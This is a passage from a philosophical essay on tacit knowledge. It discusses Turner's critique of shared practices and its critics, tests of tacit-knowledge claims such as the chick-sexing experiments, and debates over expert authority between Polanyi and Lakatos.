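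Gulick agrees that practices are not mysterious collective objects, but he finds Turner's alternative needlessly atomistic. He argues that people who play chess, baptise a baby or join a jam session do so for a purpose, and try to meet standards of excellence that a community has developed over time. A person could have the habit of moving bishops diagonally without playing chess, because a player is also trying to win and accepts that some ways of winning do not count. Gulick complains that Turner mentions this idea of practice as purposeful early in his book and then sets it aside. He also points out that participants have explicit knowledge of much that is central to a practice.

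A list of habits leaves out what people are trying to do, but it is less clear that common purposes and standards solve Turner's problem. Anyone can read the rules of chess, so players can share them without having anything hidden in common. The standards of a jam session are mostly unstated, and if the musicians are supposed to have the same ones, we still need to know how each musician acquired them. Gulick answers that newcomers identify with the goals of a practice and take responsibility for maintaining its standards. That explains why they try to meet the standards better than it explains how they come to agree about them. He could reply that rough agreement is enough, and that Turner is wrong to expect a practice to be exactly the same in everyone.

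### Exact sameness or enough likeness

David Nikkel develops this reply in a review of *Understanding the Tacit* for the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2015). He thinks Turner forces a choice between sharing everything and sharing nothing. In Nikkel's view, people share a skill, a language or a tradition when their tacit knowledge is similar. Most human bodies are much alike, so most cyclists probably keep their balance in much the same way. Even a person blind from birth can usually use colour words correctly by relying on analogies with other experiences.

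In his response in the same issue, Turner agrees that people respond similarly. He says he always meant to explain why they behave similarly, but without "a kind of hidden collective server" from which they all download the same mental contents. He is more doubtful that similar bodies explain similar thinking. The psychologist Alexander Luria found that unschooled peasants who were highly competent in practical matters could not follow simple syllogisms, whereas people with a little schooling could. Turner infers that students learn to reason this way by emulating their teachers. If so, schooling can make people alike in ways that similar bodies do not.

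Accepting that people's tacit knowledge can be alike weakens Turner's position. In *Practice Then and Now*, he says that the means of transmission would have to be free of error, and so "little short of magical", but this is true only if sharing requires exact sameness. Ordinary training can make people similar, which is all we usually mean by sharing. Two sisters can share an accent without making identical sounds. If similarity is enough, people can share tacit knowledge, and few people would deny what remains of Turner's claim, that nobody's tacit knowledge is guaranteed to match anyone else's exactly.

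Turner's argument is more damaging to practice theorists, however. He emphasises that they usually want practices to have causal priority over individuals and to exist independently of them, which Durkheim called externality. Similar habits in many people do not amount to a further thing that could have caused those habits. The theorist also has to show that the habits are similar, and similar conduct is poor evidence of that, though how poor depends on the task. There are few ways to keep a bicycle upright, so people who can ride probably have similar habits, but there are many ways to get a sum right, so people who do may have different ones.

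### Putting the tacit into words

Turner's doubts about shared contents led him to a different view of how people make tacit knowledge explicit. In *Making the Tacit Explicit*, Turner (2012) points out that the assumptions people seem to have depend on who is asking. He proposes that a speaker constructs an explanation "on the fly" to repair an inference that a particular audience has failed to make, rather than reporting an assumption already in the speaker's mind. The speaker can do this because people have a capacity to understand one another that does not itself depend on concepts.

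Turner describes a case that fits this account in *An Interview with Stephen Turner*, which Elizabeth Shove and Manuel Baeriswyl conducted for the first volume of the *Journal of Practice Theory* (1 March 2025). He once had a Chinese head of department who would go silent during their conversations. Thinking he had been unclear, Turner would put his point more forcefully, and the silence would deepen. He eventually learned from a travel guide that Chinese people reacted this way when they didn't like what someone was saying. The head of department may never have had such a sentence in mind. The sentence was written for foreigners, and a person who already responded to silence in the expected way would not have needed it.

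If Turner is right, PC and PA both need rethinking. They are claims about whether people can articulate everything they know, which suggests a fixed stock of knowledge that a speaker could in principle work through. On Turner's view there is no such stock, because a new audience may need an explanation that no one has had to construct before. His view also makes it harder to tell whether an explanation is true of the speaker. Ben might explain the series to a classmate by telling her to add two each time. She would then continue it correctly, even though Ben had not described what he does himself. An explanation can therefore work for its audience without making the speaker's tacit knowledge explicit.

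In the interview, Turner still accepts his 2001 definition of practices as the learned, non-linguistic conditions for an activity. But he now puts more weight on how the private and the public interact, and especially on public objects, which he says we do share. People orient themselves to the same objects, which can coordinate their actions without giving them a common mental state.

Shove asked Turner how a standard screw thread fits into his account. Turner answered that standardisation makes sharing less directly interpersonal. Polanyi's scientists learned by working beside other scientists until their patterns of thought matched, though never perfectly, whereas someone with a plumbing problem can now watch a video and buy a fitting that is the same everywhere. Much of what our ancestors had to know is built into such objects, so we can use them without that knowledge. Shove suggested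 that this brings Turner closer to theorists who say that people and objects carry practices. Turner told Shove and colleagues that whether they do is an empirical question, and that he would look to cognitive science for an answer.

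## Whether an appeal to tacit knowledge explains anything or can be tested

Part of Turner's complaint about shared practices was that nobody can detect them except through the behaviour they are supposed to explain. Critics have made the same complaint about tacit knowledge in general, including the knowledge of a single person. Suppose that a toolmaker gets a finish his apprentices can't match, even when they follow his instructions exactly, and someone says that he has tacit knowledge. The objection runs:

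1. People credit someone with tacit knowledge when the person performs well and every explicit account of how they do it falls short.
2. The only evidence for the tacit knowledge is the performance.
3. So saying that the person performs well because of tacit knowledge only says that they perform well and that nobody has explained how.
4. If someone later puts part of the knowledge into words, a defender can reply that there was more.
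5. The defender can give this reply to any account, however good, so nothing could show that the claim is false.

If steps 1 to 3 are right, the appeal to tacit knowledge is empty. If steps 4 and 5 are also right, it can be used to defeat any opposing argument.

Polanyi himself comes close to arguing this way. His first example in *The Tacit Dimension* is that we can recognise a face among a million but usually cannot say how. He then notes that the police had recently introduced a method for getting much of this knowledge from witnesses, who picked noses, mouths and other features from a collection of pictures and combined them into a likeness. Bartholomaei (2005), in *To Know is to Be*, cites this method as a case of making tacit knowledge explicit. Polanyi did not think the method counted against him. He argued that the witness knew more than he could tell before the police produced the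 pictures, which is true but supports only the weak claim. He added that the witness still cannot say how he matches the pictures to his memory. If a psychologist explained the matching, Polanyi could presumably make the same reply about whatever the explanation left out.

Economists often use tacit knowledge to explain why some firms or regions do better than others. In *What does tacit knowledge actually explain?*, Perraton and Tarrant (2007) complain that their colleagues treat it "virtually as a fact" instead of as a hypothesis that needs clarifying and testing. They argue that the term is just a name for something the observer does not understand, and so explains nothing. In *More on Tacit Knowledge*, Foss (2007) agrees that it is very often a redescription of what it is supposed to explain.

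Perraton and Tarrant took their critique from social philosophy, where Nigel Pleasants published *Nothing is Concealed* (1996), an article about removing tacit knowledge and rules from the centre of social theory. In a later book, Pleasants draws on Wittgenstein to argue that the "transcendental social rules" of critical social theorists are incoherent. Perraton and Tarrant also find it implausible that people tacitly follow rules. Kripke's question about "plus" and "quus" gives one reason to agree with them, because it is at least as hard to answer when a person cannot state her rule. But this is a problem only for people who think of tacit knowledge as a set of unspoken rules, a view Ryle had already rejected.

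The claim that "tacit" just means "not understood by the observer" doesn't fit Polanyi's cyclist. Polanyi understood how a cyclist balances well enough to give a formula for it, and he still called the cyclist's knowledge tacit. Perraton and Tarrant could reply that physics is the whole explanation in this case. That seems right about balance, but calling the knowledge tacit also implies that a beginner will learn by practising and not by reading the formula. This prediction goes beyond the performance we wanted to explain, and it could be false. Collins made a similar claim in his study of laser builders, which a single laboratory could have refuted by building a working laser from published papers alone.

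### The displaced codebook

Cowan, David and Foray (2000), in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, offer a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge. As Bartholomaei explains, they distinguish between knowledge that people have articulated, knowledge that people could articulate but haven't, and knowledge that nobody can articulate. They say little about the third kind, because nobody has to decide whether to codify something that can't be codified.

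Cowan and colleagues are more interested in knowledge that only looks tacit. To write or read codified knowledge, people need a set of codes, or "codebook", which works rather like a dictionary. Members of a close-knit group may know their codebook so well that they never refer to it. An outsider hears the jargon, sees no manual, and concludes that the group relies on a great deal of tacit knowledge. Cowan and colleagues call such a codebook "displaced". A sceptic can therefore look for a codebook behind an apparently inexpressible skill, which might come from a textbook that everyone in the group read years ago.

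Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall replied in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002) that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without losing some of its original characteristics. Ryle's example of the stupid chess player supports them, because the player knew the whole codebook by heart and still played badly. But anyone who makes this claim should also specify what is lost, because otherwise they are only asserting that something was left out.

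### Which claims a test could refute

A teacher can refute the claim "Nobody can teach this skill in words" by teaching the skill in words. Confirming the claim is harder, since a lesson might fail only because it was a bad lesson. But no lesson could refute the claim "Something always remains tacit", because its defenders can always point to something the pupil needed in order to understand the lesson.

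This doesn't make the general claim meaningless. PC, the claim that people can fully codify all knowledge, is in much the same position, since its defenders can always say that nobody has tried hard enough yet. Both are philosophical theses, and we have to judge them by arguments such as Ryle's and Wittgenstein's. But if all knowledge has a tacit part, that fact can't explain why one laboratory built a working laser and another did not. To explain the difference, someone has to say what the successful builders knew that the others didn't, and a test could refute this more specific claim.

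In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit:

- Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people stand to one another. For example, one person is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the other needs to hear.
- Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the limits of human bodies and brains. Cyclists can't balance by following Polanyi's formula because they can't calculate fast enough.
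- Collective tacit knowledge is what people can learn only by living in a society, such as how cyclists and drivers in a particular city make room for each other.

Collins calls relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge weak, medium and strong, according to how much they resist being made explicit. Each needs a different test. We can test for relational knowledge by getting people to talk more freely. We could test for somatic knowledge by changing the conditions. Collins suggests that if gravity were very weak and a bicycle fell slowly, a rider might be able to balance by following the rules. The claim about collective knowledge would be false if a stranger could learn to fit in from written descriptions alone. This is the hardest to test, because a stranger who can read the descriptions has already learned a language by living in some society.

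Thornton objects in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* that Collins is really classifying tasks. Collins defines the explicit in terms of "strings", which are physical things with patterns on them, such as printed pages or sound waves. He counts a task as explicable if, among other things, someone can explain it scientifically or build a machine to do it. He therefore says cycling is "not quite so tacit after all", because a robot with fast enough reactions might ride using Polanyi's formula. Thornton calls this "action at a distance", since it is strange that a robot somewhere else could change what a human cyclist knows. Collins also says that a person doing such a task is like a complicated cat, dog, tree or sieve, although he accepts that a sieve knows nothing.

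Thornton seems right that this is not a classification of knowledge. It is still useful for deciding what to test, because people can check whether someone can describe or mechanise a task. But someone who does either may still not have described what the performer knows.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Chick-sexers are a good test case because they often report that they don't know how they decide. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, quotes one who told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Such reports interest philosophers because they suggest that a person can know something without being able to give any reason for it.

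Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professional sexers who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years. The sexers estimated that they had taken about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and about three years, at roughly a million birds a year, to reach their best. At their best they averaged 99.4% accuracy at 960 birds an hour. Unlike the sexers in the history that Thornton cites in *Tacit knowledge second stab*, none of these five remembered learning from simple diagrams, perhaps because different schools trained people differently. They had learned by sexing live birds, which experts then checked.

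Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see what distinguished the males from the females in a published set of 18 pictures of chicks. He and Shiffrar then visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part that mattered in each picture. He circled the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. Knowing where to look, the psychologists noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, and he agreed that it was the right one to look for.

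They then tested whether this was enough to teach novices. They asked 36 students and academics with no experience of chick-sexing to judge the 18 pictures. The novices knew that half were male but were not told whether their answers were right. Half the novices then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between or just above their ends. According to the instructions, a male bead would look round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female one flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the pictures again in a different order.

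The novices who read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84% correct, while those who did not fell from 59% to 54.1%, so seeing the pictures twice does not explain the improvement. The five professionals scored only 72%, partly because the pictures were originally chosen to show rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the results by how common each type was, the professionals scored 84.1% and the instructed novices 89.8%.

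The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the novices' accuracy and the professionals' was 0.21 before the instructions and 0.82 afterwards. This is better evidence than the scores alone that the two groups used the same cue, since people who use different methods can get the same right answers but are less likely to make the same mistakes. The evidence is not conclusive, because some photographs made a concave bead look convex, which could have misled anyone who looked in the right place.

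So people can say what chick-sexers see, at least for the common types, though there is more to the skill than this. Biederman and Shiffrar did not test whether the novices could handle a live bird, and they doubted that the novices could match professionals on the job. They also thought that experts recognise the rarest types by remembering individual examples. But these gaps are specific, and each can be investigated. For example, Biederman and Shiffrar suggested that an album of rare types might save trainees years of practice.

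The instruction sheet included example drawings as well as words. Gascoigne and Thornton could therefore say that the experiment supports PA better than PC, because the novices may have needed to see what "round" meant in this case. Nobody received the words without the drawings, so the experiment can't settle this.

Horsey gives other reasons not to conclude that a skill can't be explained just because experts say they can't explain it. Most people feel that they recognise printed words at a glance. But when experimenters asked whether a word on a screen named a flower, people often said yes to "rows", which suggests that they were turning the letters into sounds without noticing. When Britain needed more people who could identify aircraft in 1940, the existing experts had no idea how they had learned to do it. The training centres had to work out by trial and error how to teach it, and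 today's instructors tell soldiers which features to look for.

### Trainee doctors and Polanyi's paradox

*Measuring Tacit Knowledge* (Klein 2016) describes how David Chan studied tacit knowledge in trainee physicians without trying to put it into words. Chan compared trainees who had similar explicit knowledge but different amounts of experience. Trainees accounted for much more of the variation in medical practice when they were more experienced than the peer they worked with. The same trainees became more alike over time on services run by specialists, where there is arguably more explicit knowledge, but not in general medicine. Chan found that differences in the trainees' preferences and ability explained little of the variation.

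These results are consistent with tacit knowledge that doctors gain only from experience. But Chan measured the difference that remains when explicit knowledge is held roughly fixed, and experience brings other things besides tacit knowledge. A senior trainee may be more confident, or may get their way more often because a junior colleague defers to them. They may also have picked up facts about the hospital that they could easily state if asked. Klein separately questions measuring outcomes by spending. A more direct test would be to ask the experienced trainees for their reasons, teach these to the newer ones, and see how much of the difference disappeared.

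In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor also used Polanyi's idea to predict that tasks requiring judgement and common sense would be hard to automate, because programmers cannot write down steps that nobody can state. This is an obstacle for software that follows hand-written rules, but machine-learning systems can learn from examples. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, although nobody had written down how strong players judge a position. So a task can be automated even if nobody can describe how people do it. This does not show that AlphaGo made the players' knowledge explicit, because its numerical settings do not describe how a Go player recognises a good move. The case is another reason to accept Thornton's distinction between a task and a person's knowledge of it.

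### Experts who cannot state their standards

If experts judge by standards they can't state, it is hard for anyone else to challenge them. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought this made Polanyi's view of science dangerous, and accused him of swinging "towards conservative authoritarianism". Both men wanted to keep political parties from deciding scientific questions, as the Soviet Communist Party had done in genetics. According to Palló's *Anti-Totalitarian Research Programs and Their Tacit Components*, Polanyi wanted to leave such decisions to the scientific community, while Lakatos wanted rational rules for telling science from pseudoscience.

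Lakatos used the word "elitism" for the view that there are good and bad theories but only experienced scientists can tell which is which. In *Lakatos, Reason and History*, Forrai answers Lakatos's three objections to this view. Lakatos argued that we need standards for judging theories before we can know which experts to trust. Forrai replies that we start by trusting parents and teachers, without any rules, and they direct us to other authorities. Lakatos also said that elitists would have to count every change of expert opinion as progress, but Forrai points out that they can allow that experts may later decide they were wrong. Lakatos's third objection is that elitism gives no guidance when the experts disagree, and Forrai replies that we can wait until they have sorted it out.

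Forrai thinks Lakatos would have considered these answers irrelevant, because he wanted judgements of theories not to depend on anything local or personal. Yet Lakatos also proposed to test rules of scientific method by checking whether their results in particular cases agreed with the judgements of leading scientists. To do this, he had to trust some expert judgements before he had the rules.

Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that scientific authority is "established between scientists, not above them". No scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these neighbourhoods overlap until they cover the whole. He adds that the profession values originality, which encourages scientists to challenge accepted views. But he accepts that scientific opinion is sometimes wrong, and that scientists as a body have authority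 over the public. He is better at explaining how scientists check each other than how outsiders could check them.

Outsiders can sometimes judge experts by their results. In the 1960s one hatchery paid chick sexers for each bird they got right and charged them 35 times as much for each mistake. The manager didn't need to know how they decided, because someone could always cut open a doubtful chick to check its sex. Scientists are often harder to check this way. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire passed on far more energy than physicists thought possible. Polanyi says the physicists he asked could find no fault with the experiments, but none believed the results or thought the experiments worth repeating. He thinks they missed nothing by ignoring Rayleigh, but at the time a member of the public could only have taken their word for it.

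Experts may also benefit from saying that their knowledge can't be written down. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that people have used the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge in labour conflicts and to defend professional autonomy. He suggests that sociologists should study these uses rather than treat tacit knowledge as something people or groups possess. For example, a craftsman might tell a manager that nobody could learn his job from a manual. He may be right, but he also has a motive to say so, because a manual would make him easier to replace. The manager has the opposite incentive and may underestimate what a manual would leave out. They could settle at least part of the disagreement by writing the manual and seeing how well a newcomer does with it.
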